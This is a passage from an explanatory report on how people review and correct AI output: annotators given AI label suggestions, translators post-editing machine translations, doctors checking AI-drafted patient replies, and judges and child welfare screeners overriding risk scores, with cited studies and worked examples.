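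The experiment measured only undercorrection, because every suggested grade was wrong. A teacher who distrusted AI and changed every grade would have looked like a good reviewer.

Teachers can also disagree about what grade is fair. Several commented that a grade should take account of illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home. A teacher who gives 4 to a student who earned 2 may have counted the answers correctly and decided to be kind. Kindness can't easily explain the difference between the AI and colleague labels, because the researchers assigned them at random, but it could explain a good part of the error that remained under both labels.

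### When careful annotators disagree

Many labelling tasks leave far more room for judgment than counting right answers. Suppose two annotators read the comment "You people never learn", and only one marks it as offensive. The other may have clicked through without reading, or the instructions may not explain whether an insult counts when it doesn't name a group. Or both may have read the comment carefully and understood the instructions, but one has often heard those words used against people like them.

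A project manager can partly tell these causes apart. Careless annotators contradict themselves when they see the same comment again a week later. If the instructions are the problem, a clearer rule should bring most annotators together. If annotators still disagree under the clearer rule, and each gives the same answer each time, they probably hold different views.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) gives an example of unclear boundaries. An AI and human coders classified how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. One question had four possible answers, and where two human coders agreed on an answer, the AI chose the same one only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the four answers into two (the chatbot kept its claim or dropped it), this rose to 85.2%, so most of the disagreement was over finer distinctions.

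In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators looking for hostile speech about autistic people struggled to distinguish explicit from implicit hate speech. Guidelines and examples weren't enough, because they couldn't cover everyone's perspective. Group discussions helped the annotators understand each other's reasoning, and they eventually proposed simpler labels.

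Who the annotators are also affects the labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, reviews research linking hate speech labels to annotators' identity, beliefs and experience. In one study it covers, amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had training. The paper also argues that members of one community can disagree about the same word, so adding one annotator from that community doesn't capture its view.

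Overcorrection and undercorrection have no clear meaning for labels that have no right answer. If an AI marks a comment as harmless and a reviewer changes it to offensive, nobody can look up whether the AI was right. Researchers therefore tend to measure how often annotators agree and treat high agreement as a sign of quality.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label comments at random will sometimes agree by luck, so a raw percentage of agreement flatters them. *Cohen's kappa* removes the luck:

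kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators each read 100 comments. They call the same 20 offensive and the same 60 harmless, and each calls 10 comments offensive that the other calls harmless. They agree on 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each has called 30% of the comments offensive. If they had picked that share at random, they would both say "offensive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of comments and both say "harmless" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

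If offensive comments are rare, the annotators might both call 2 offensive and both call 78 harmless, while each again marks 10 on their own. They still agree on 80 comments, but each has called only 12% offensive, so chance agreement is about 0.79 and kappa drops to 0.05. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that uneven categories can lower kappa even when raw agreement is high, and recommends reading several measures together. Here the low kappa is informative because the two annotators hardly ever agree on which comments are offensive.

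Researchers use *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure similar to kappa, when there are more than two annotators. Piot, Otero and colleagues object that kappa counts disagreement about hate speech as error when it may reflect a meaningful diversity of views, and alpha has the same limitation.

The measures are also weak evidence of reliability unless the annotators worked independently. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three annotators labelled 299 items, then discussed their disagreements before settling their final labels. The paper cautions that agreement among those final labels isn't agreement between independent annotators. Annotators who never speak to each other can also lose their independence if they all see the same AI suggestion.

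### How a shared suggestion raises agreement

Suppose half the comments in a set are offensive by an agreed standard. Two annotators who work alone are each right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 56.25% of comments and both are wrong on 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.25.

If both annotators then see labels from an AI that is right 70% of the time, and each accepts its label without thinking on a random half of the comments, each annotator's accuracy falls to 72.5%, halfway between their unaided accuracy and the AI's. But on a quarter of the comments both copy the AI, so they agree whether or not it is right. Overall agreement rises to about 71%, and kappa to 0.41. The labels are now less accurate but look more reliable, as happened with the two oncologists who outlined the prostate. With an AI that was 90% accurate, agreement and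 accuracy would both have risen, so a higher kappa can't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly real annotators follow AI-suggested labels. Their 410 online workers labelled quotes from recorded community conversations. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York City and a list of 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote in each condition.

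| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the majority's labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score combines the share of the AI's labels that appear in the reference standard with the share of the reference standard's labels that the AI found. A score of 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose from poor to fairly good only because the annotators who produced the reference standard had seen its answers. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions.

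Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 most often when its answers were already highlighted. The suggestions didn't save any time, although part of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful they were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as those who had no help.

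Without the AI's suggestions, majority vote gave the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, tied for the lowest count of any reason or theme in the list. With the suggestions, 19 quotes received that label. A health department counting the labels could therefore reach a different conclusion about why people get vaccinated.

This doesn't prove that the labels got worse. The unaided annotators agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a team relying on assisted labels needs some reason to think the AI understands a theme better than the annotators do. The AI's score isn't such a reason if the AI helped write the answers it is scored against. A team can avoid this problem by setting aside some items for people to label before anyone sees a suggestion.

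A newer AI might give better suggestions, but the scoring would be just as circular. Expert annotators might resist suggestions more than online workers do, but the experiment didn't test this.

Newer studies have found effects of different sizes. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, asked the same people to label social media comments about housing, first unaided and then by editing an AI's labels. Agreement was much higher the second time, and the mix of labels changed significantly. Practice may have contributed, since the assisted round came second. But the AI's labels showed no similar shift, which suggests the change came from the annotators rather than the comments.

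In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, 18 annotators labelled events in ambiguous videos and marked when each began and ended. With AI suggestions, they were 23% faster on average and more consistent with each other. Their labels matched a consensus of human annotators about as well as they did without suggestions. The researchers think the suggestions mostly helped people choose the same start and end points, and many small differences in those points probably have no meaning. Greater agreement may be harmless in such cases, but the experiment was small.

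*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that AI hints had almost no effect on agreement between annotators looking for hate speech in posts that combine text and images. Kappa was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. But the annotators working without hints had already labelled other posts with hints, so they may have picked up the AI's way of judging. After the researchers filtered the labels, kappa was 0.94 in both cases, though removing disputed items always raises agreement, whatever the quality of the remaining labels.

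### What a majority vote removes

Most projects combine several annotators' labels into one by majority vote. This works well against careless mistakes, because two people seldom make the same one on the same item. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders. Replacing the individual coders' labels with their majority label averaged out some of the variation between individuals and raised agreement between people and AI by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha. A majority vote among the models raised it by 0.07.

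If that variation reflects real differences of view, averaging it out loses information. Suppose 30% of people would find each of 1,000 comments offensive, and five randomly chosen annotators vote on each one. A majority will call a comment offensive only about 16% of the time, so the finished dataset marks about 160 comments as offensive and 840 as harmless, although the same share of people would object to each one. Chance determines which comments get which label. Labels like these don't show a model trained on them that anyone objected to the 840.

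When a reviewer who holds the minority view changes a label that matches the majority's, the scoring counts the change as an overcorrection. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) cites earlier work by Plank and by Davani and colleagues arguing that a single gold-standard label hides real differences in judgment. Keeping every annotator's label alongside the majority label preserves those differences and takes almost no extra effort.

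Voting can also make labels less accurate when a right answer exists. If each annotator has a 60% chance of being wrong on an item, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a labelling experiment in which collecting more judgments made the group's answer wrong more often where the average annotator was usually wrong. Beck and colleagues' participants caught only 31% of the errors that required the accounting rules, and would have caught even fewer by majority vote.

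AI could help represent groups that a vote overlooks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that language models can sometimes predict a group's average judgment better than human annotators can, including annotators from that group. In one of its examples, an older annotator guessing how young people would react to the slang "slay" may think only of the young people they know, or may read the word as violent. But an average for each group still leaves out people who disagree with their own group, as many do about reclaimed slurs.

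### Letting an expert judge both sides blind

If agreement can't establish quality, a team can ask an independent expert to compare labels without knowing who produced them. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tried this on 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI tool. Three trained people and five language models labelled the messages separately, using 72 themes. Nobody corrected anyone else's labels, but the results bear on what correction would have achieved.

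For each message, the researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of labels both sides chose by the number at least one side chose. The human coders scored 0.52 with each other and 0.30 with the models. By the usual standard, the models had done poorly, and a human reviewer would be expected to improve their labels.

The expert, a former schoolteacher with a doctorate in education, disagreed. The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person's labels and a model's, and chose the person's in 51.5% of them, which is no different from chance. The models varied a lot, with the expert preferring Claude Opus 4.8's labels in 59% of its comparisons with people and the much older GPT-4o's in 40%.

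The results also varied widely between themes, which the averages don't show. The human coders agreed fairly well on when a message was about English language skills, but the expert supported this label 61% of the time when only a model had applied it and 30% when only people had. The coders seem to have shared a habit of using the label too rarely. For "tiered scaffolding" (giving students different levels of support), the expert supported the label 86% of the time when only people had applied it and 27% when only a model had.

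By this expert's standard, a coder who reviewed the models' labels would probably have improved the labels for the second theme and made those for the first worse. Checking whether the coders agreed with each other would not have revealed the problem, because they shared the habit that caused it. The percentages for single themes come from few comparisons, typically about 18, and they all depend on one person's judgment. Another expert might have sided with the coders, so a team using this method should ask several experts and measure how often they agree before they discuss their answers.

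## Editing machine-written text: translations and replies to patients

Editing a page of text involves hundreds of choices, rather than the single choice from a list involved in correcting a label, and most sentences can be written well in several ways. Before rewriting a machine's translation, an editor has to compare it with the original and decide whether an odd phrase is a mistake or just not how they would have put it. They also have to notice what is missing, such as a clause the software skipped. Translators call this job *post-editing*. Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients do much the same, but compare the draft with the patient's message and medical record.

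Fluent drafts make mistakes harder to spot. When software writes broken sentences, the editor knows where to look, but a modern system can get the meaning wrong in a fluent sentence. *Association Between Machine Translation Post-Editing and Post-Editors’ Cognition* (2026), a review of eye-tracking studies, explains that seeing a draft first can speed up an editor's work while making them less vigilant.

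### Time, typing and mental effort

*Cognitive load* is the demand a task places on a person's attention and working memory. Mental effort is how much attention the person gives the task. The two can differ because an editor who trusts the software may skim a translated drug leaflet, even though checking it is demanding.

Researchers can easily record an editor's time and keystrokes. Mental effort is harder to observe, so they look for signs of it in pauses and eye movements, or ask editors how hard the work felt. *Measuring translation trainees’ effort in AI-assisted post-editing* (2025) combines eye tracking, key logging and self-ratings because no single measure is complete.

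The most common measure of how much an editor changed is the *edit rate*, the number of edits divided by the number of words in the edited text. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase. Suppose an AI translates a line of a leaflet as "Take one pill twice a day with food, and ring the clinic if pain does not improve within a week." An editor who changes "pill" to "tablet", "ring" to "call" and "within" to "in" has made three edits in a 20-word line, so the edit rate is 3/20, or 15%.

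A second editor checks the original, sees that the patient should take the tablet once a day, and changes "twice" to "once". The edit rate is only 5%, but this editor has prevented a double dose. Checking the original may also have taken this editor more time and thought. A low edit rate can therefore mean that the draft was good, that the editor found the one error that mattered, or that nobody checked.

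The eye-tracking review pools 193 results from 19 studies and reports a correlation of 0.47 between post-editing and editors' cognition. We can't tell from this correlation whether editing takes more or less mental effort than translating, because converting the results to a common scale discarded the direction of some of them.

### What editors fix in translations

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted what editors did to French machine translations of English research abstracts. The abstracts were about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Sixteen researchers in that field and four people with a background in translation or linguistics edited the output of three commercial systems. Annotators then marked the errors in 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

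The quality score starts at 100. A minor error lowers it by 1 point, a major one by 5 and a critical one by 25, with the deductions scaled to 100 words of the original.

| Measure | Unedited | Edited by field researchers | Edited by translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 61.7 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| Errors repaired | – | 255 | 194 |
| Errors changed but still wrong | – | 30 | 33 |
| Errors left alone | – | 68 | 131 |
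| Correct text made wrong | – | 33 | 26 |
| Correct text reworded, still correct | – | 99 | 49 |

The researchers fixed 72% of the errors in the drafts and the translators 54%, mainly because the translators left more errors untouched. Many of the errors involved specialist terms. The three systems averaged between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per text. The researchers' edits reduced the average to 1.6, and the translators' edits reduced it to 2.6.

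The researchers had expertise, and they often knew exactly what the original meant because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers. A translator can't always tell that a plausible French term isn't the one the field uses, just as people checking emissions figures missed errors that they needed to know the accounting rules to spot. The comparison between researchers and translators is rough because there were only four translators, and all the critical errors left after editing were in one text edited by one of them.

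The size of the improvement is also uncertain. COMET, a neural network that scores translations, rated the edited texts less than one point higher than the unedited ones. The human annotators rated them 16 to 26 points higher, but they could see the draft next to the edited version, which may have made the edits look more valuable. A separate experiment with professional translators still gives good reason to trust people over the automatic score here. In that experiment, a related scoring system gave edited medical texts no higher scores than unedited ones, although human judges rated the edited texts clearly better.

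That experiment, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), involved 42 professionals translating from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main part, 24 of them edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Six other translators per language then scored a sample and found that editing often brought a passage close to a perfect score. Faster editors improved the texts about as much as slower ones, so editing time was a poor measure of how carefully someone had worked.

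The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the drafts to test how closely the translators were checking. For example, they deleted the "no" from "no significant differences" and replaced one enzyme's name with another's. Some translators worked on plain text, while others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights came either from software or from earlier translators' edits. Translators who saw them corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors.

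Yet most translators said afterwards that the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called them a distraction. So a tool can help people catch errors without their noticing the benefit. The highlights also made most of the editors faster on social media posts but slower on medical texts, perhaps because they stopped to check highlighted terms. Only three translators per language worked with each type of highlight, so the details could easily depend on who was in which group.

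### Changes of taste and changes of substance

Editors make many changes of taste, which replace one acceptable wording with another, like "pill" with "tablet" in the leaflet, and many changes of substance, which correct or introduce an error. In the French study, 24% of the researchers' changes and 16% of the translators' replaced correct text with different correct text. The researchers' edit rate was roughly twice the translators' for every system. Minder and colleagues suggest that people trained in translation had either learned to make only necessary changes or didn't recognise some of the errors. Based on the repair figures, both explanations appear to be true.

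In a check on *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak language tests for AI, annotators looked at 30 machine translations that a native speaker had chosen to edit and 30 that the speaker had left alone. They judged that 16 of the 30 edited translations had already been accurate enough, so the speaker had edited about twice as many as necessary. Among those left alone, they found only one that needed work, because it didn't start with a capital letter. Nearly all of the edits still improved the text a little, although in one case the speaker accidentally typed the same word twice.

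Rewriting correct text to suit the editor's taste takes time and can introduce errors. When the field researchers in the French study changed something that was already right, they made it wrong 25% of the time (33 of 132 changes). For the translators, the figure was 35% (26 of 75). An editor who can't say what is wrong with a phrase should therefore probably leave it. Correct text does sometimes need changing, such as when a company wants the same product name throughout a manual, but in that case the editor can say what is wrong.

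How much an editor changes also depends on the editor. Without highlights, the translators working into Italian changed 5% of the text, and those working into Dutch changed 14%. Sarti and colleagues found that translators varied widely in how often they left a passage unedited. This variation looks like reviewer noise, though some of it may reflect real differences between the drafts in the two languages.

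Having a language model do the editing may not reduce unnecessary changes. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52.2% of the passages in translations drafted by other people, while language models editing the same kind of draft changed 87% to 99%. The models also tended to rewrite passages that were already free and natural and to leave overly literal ones, whereas human editors were slightly more likely to revise the literal ones.

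### Does editing still help the best translation systems?

Sarti and colleagues used an open translation model small enough for researchers to run themselves and chose texts in which it made mistakes. Minder and colleagues used ordinary commercial translation software. Neither result shows what an editor would add to the output of the strongest language models of 2026.

Judging by the French counts, editing by the field researchers or the translators would stop reducing the number of errors once the software made about an eighth as many as it did in the study. The field researchers repaired 72% of the 353 errors in the drafts and introduced 33. If they still repaired 72% and introduced 33, they would break even at about 46 errors in the drafts, or 13% of the original number. The translators' figures also give 13%. Like the earlier break-even figures, this estimate assumes that people would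 introduce just as many errors into a better draft and that all errors are equally bad.

Some systems may already be near that point for some texts. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the human translations that WMT, an annual translation contest, has used as its reference standard. Expert annotators mark errors in both these translations and the machthe machine entries. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, the human translations for the three pairs ranked between second and ninth. Across the three years, 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the languages.

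Kim and colleagues didn't test editing. Someone whose own translation would be worse than the machine's may still spot a wrong name or a missing "not". But if they rewrite the draft until it reads like their own work, they will probably make it worse. The rankings are also less reliable than they look, because people who mark translation errors often disagree. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement varied a lot with the languages, the subject and the marking scheme. It also found that for some tasks a language model agreed with a human annotator about as well as two humans agreed with each other.

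Whether a machine translation is good enough to leave unedited depends heavily on the language. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators judged 148 sections of hospital instructions in each of four languages without knowing whether AI or a professional had translated them. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could affect the patient's care.

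| Language | AI, unedited | Professional translator |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

About one in 15 sections of the Spanish text had a serious error, compared with nearly every section of the Somali text. An editor could easily stop looking for errors in the Spanish, and might finish the Somali sooner by translating it from scratch. The study didn't include edited versions, so it can't show how many of these errors an editor would have caught.

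Neither the French study nor the Italian and Dutch one had people translate the same texts from scratch, so they can't show whether editing is better. *Time Is Effort* (2025) cites experiments from 2009 to 2013 in which editors worked faster than people translating from scratch, and sometimes produced better translations. Machine drafts have improved greatly since then, which should save editors more typing but also leaves fewer obvious mistakes to alert them to the subtle ones.

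Future comparisons may be harder to interpret, because WMT (2026) announced that its reference translations for that year would be edited machine output or synthetically generated. Edited references favour systems whose output resembles the draft, the same flaw found in reference labels made with AI suggestions.

### Doctors who miss errors in drafted replies

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals use a language model to draft the replies. The doctor can edit the draft, send it unchanged, or write a new reply.

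In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that, in a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, either false statements or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors failed to fix 66.6% of the faulty drafts. In each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error. Only one doctor addressed all four errors.

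According to epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The two reports together imply that in another fifth to a third of cases, doctors edited the draft, perhaps by adding a greeting or tidying a sentence, but left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how much checking its doctors do.

PcMED Project reports that 95% of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy, 75% found them safe to use, and 80% said that they reduced cognitive workload.

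These figures show a great deal of undercorrection, but they don't show that drafts make doctors' replies worse. The simulation had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, who would also have forgotten things and made mistakes. The reported figures also don't show how often doctors made one of the 14 sound drafts worse. The sample was small. Doctors may also check more carefully when a real patient will read the reply, and less carefully when they are busy or tired near the end of a long inbox.

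### Less effort without less time

Three hospital studies of drafted replies in routine use found no overall saving of time:

- *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* covered 122 doctors in San Diego. They spent longer reading messages and just as long replying, and their replies became significantly longer.
- In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used 20% of the drafts during a five-week pilot. Reading, writing and reply times didn't change, but clinicians' scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved.
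- *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, from a hospital that doesn't work in English, found that clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. They wrote those replies faster, but took longer to read and decide what to do, so the total time was similar.

Reading a draft takes time even if the doctor discards it. Suppose each draft takes 15 seconds to read and a usable one saves a minute of writing. For 100 messages, the doctor spends 25 minutes reading drafts. If 20 are usable, they save 20 minutes of writing, so the doctor loses 5 minutes overall. If 58 are usable, the doctor saves 33 minutes overall. The third hospital saw no such gain, which suggests that reading and deciding took longer than 15 seconds, or that the drafts saved less than a minute each.

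The improvement in how doctors felt may still be real. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* suggests that editing may be less taxing than writing. Writing a sympathetic reply to a worried patient at the end of the day is more tiring than editing one, even if both take three minutes. Less exhaustion would help a hospital that struggles to keep its doctors. But none of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to receive drafts, and people trying a new tool they expect to like may report feeling better for that reason alone.

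The same change could also explain the missed errors. A doctor who starts with an empty reply has to work out what might be wrong and what they need to ask. With a draft, they can judge whether each sentence sounds reasonable, which is much easier and usually gives the same result. This doesn't catch omissions, because every sentence in the draft can be reasonable while the important one is missing. Nobody has shown directly that this is why Biro's doctors missed so much. It would be worth testing whether doctors catch more errors if they note the main point of their reply before they open the draft.

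Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a real case of such an omission. A 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI's draft said the medicine might require changes to her diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so the doctor had to think about the patient and not just the text to see the problem.

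The example comes from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers warn that editing such drafts may take longer than writing a reply, but they haven't yet measured doctors' editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content.

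A pleasant tone can hide the gaps in a drafted reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small experiment in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies higher than real doctors' for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy or relevance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. In hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they sent. Doctors appear less careless in these pilots than in the simulation, perhaps because in a pilot they can ignore a draft they don't like.

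The Dartmouth team also trained language models to write more like individual doctors, which improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. Accuracy here largely means matching what doctors would write, including which questions they would ask, so some of the edits this saved were probably about substance. Others were probably about taste, and a doctor who no longer has to fix a draft's tone may read it less closely. The team plans to study how the new drafts affect doctors' workload, but it would also need to plant errors in some drafts to find out whether doctors still catch them.

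## Judges and child welfare workers overriding risk scores

A judge who needlessly keeps someone in jail before trial usually never finds out, because that person has no chance to show that they would have come to court, whereas a doctor who sends a patient a bad reply may hear about it when the patient writes back.

In many American courts, judges see a *risk score*, which estimates from past cases how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Some child welfare agencies use similar scores when someone reports that a child may be in danger. In both settings, an official makes the decision and can override the score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that most of the tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

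*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores come from a points system based on facts such as age and past convictions. The report also contains facts that the points system does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless and the details of the charge. These facts are private information for the judges, as the clinical history was for the radiologists.

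A recommendation can influence judges even if the risk score stays the same. Kentucky judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) explains that the predictions hadn't changed. Judges may have followed the recommendations because they expected less blame for a release that went wrong if the algorithm had recommended it.

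### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained, court records later show whether that person returned to court, but there is no such outcome to record when the judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which officials' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that outcomes are also missing for people who stay in jail because they can't afford bail.

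It can be misleading to fix this by assuming that the detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with the same low score, and 20 in each group would miss court if released. The algorithm recommends releasing everyone, but each judge detains 20 people. One judge notices signs of trouble that the score leaves out, while the other picks people at random.

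| | Perceptive judge | Random judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released people who miss court | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Detained people assumed to be a risk | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Apparently needless detentions | 18 | 16 |
| Truly needless detentions | 8 | 16 |

The assumption makes the perceptive judge look worse than the random one. It fails because the perceptive judge used information that isn't in the score, so the detained people differed from the released ones. The first row is a better comparison because both judges released 80 people from similar groups. Half as many of the people released by the perceptive judge missed court.

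### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues build on that kind of comparison with data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The detailed figures here come from Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper, and they report the same headline results in the published article.

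A strict judge may see less trouble from released defendants simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 85% who had the lowest risk scores.

The judges had detained some of those low-scoring people, so the researchers had to estimate how these defendants would have behaved if released. A defendant's judge depends on who is on shift, so judges see similar defendants on average, but some release little more than 70% of them and others over 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again (the *misconduct rate*). They extended a straight line through the points to estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if judges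 had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below various score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

On average, misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. These estimates depend heavily on the way the court assigns judges. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, which would have put the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

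The 90% figure is fairly robust. It fell only to 87% when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, and it was 91% when they gave more weight to more costly offences. The comparison with random choice is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9%, only 1.2 points above the estimate for releasing everyone, and that estimate could easily be off by 2 points.

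### What an average over all judges hides

If 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, about 10% did better, which is synergy. The researchers couldn't identify these judges with confidence, so they compared those who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the second group's was 1.5 points below it. A court that banned overrides because the average rate across all judges was 2.4 points above the algorithm's would lose the benefit of its best judges' decisions.

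These differences don't seem to be due to luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But a court would struggle to identify its best judges by their backgrounds. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no clear difference. Police work was the only clear predictor, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

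The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way. They differed more in how they used information the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the stronger judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

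Unrelated cases affected the weaker judges too. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Across all the judges, misconduct didn't detectably fall. This reviewer noise could keep a defendant in jail because of what a stranger had done.

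Public pressure doesn't seem to make overrides better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to their earlier behavior, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

A different algorithm can be less accurate than unaided human judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a bail score, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often decisions turned out to be wrong. The tool alone would have been wrong more often than unaided human decisions, mainly because it was too harsh. However, Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge. The 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic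 city differed so much that another judge might have produced a different result.

### Child welfare workers who saw the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of entering foster care is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation. A screener can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

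For a time, a software fault replaced certain facts about families with zeros, which made some of the tool's scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. No agency could ethically have shown screeners wrong scores on purpose, so the fault created a rare natural experiment.

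Screeners responded well when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The underscored families in the 11 to 15 range also seem to have needed attention, since the county opened a case after more than half of their investigations, compared with 15% for other cases in that range.

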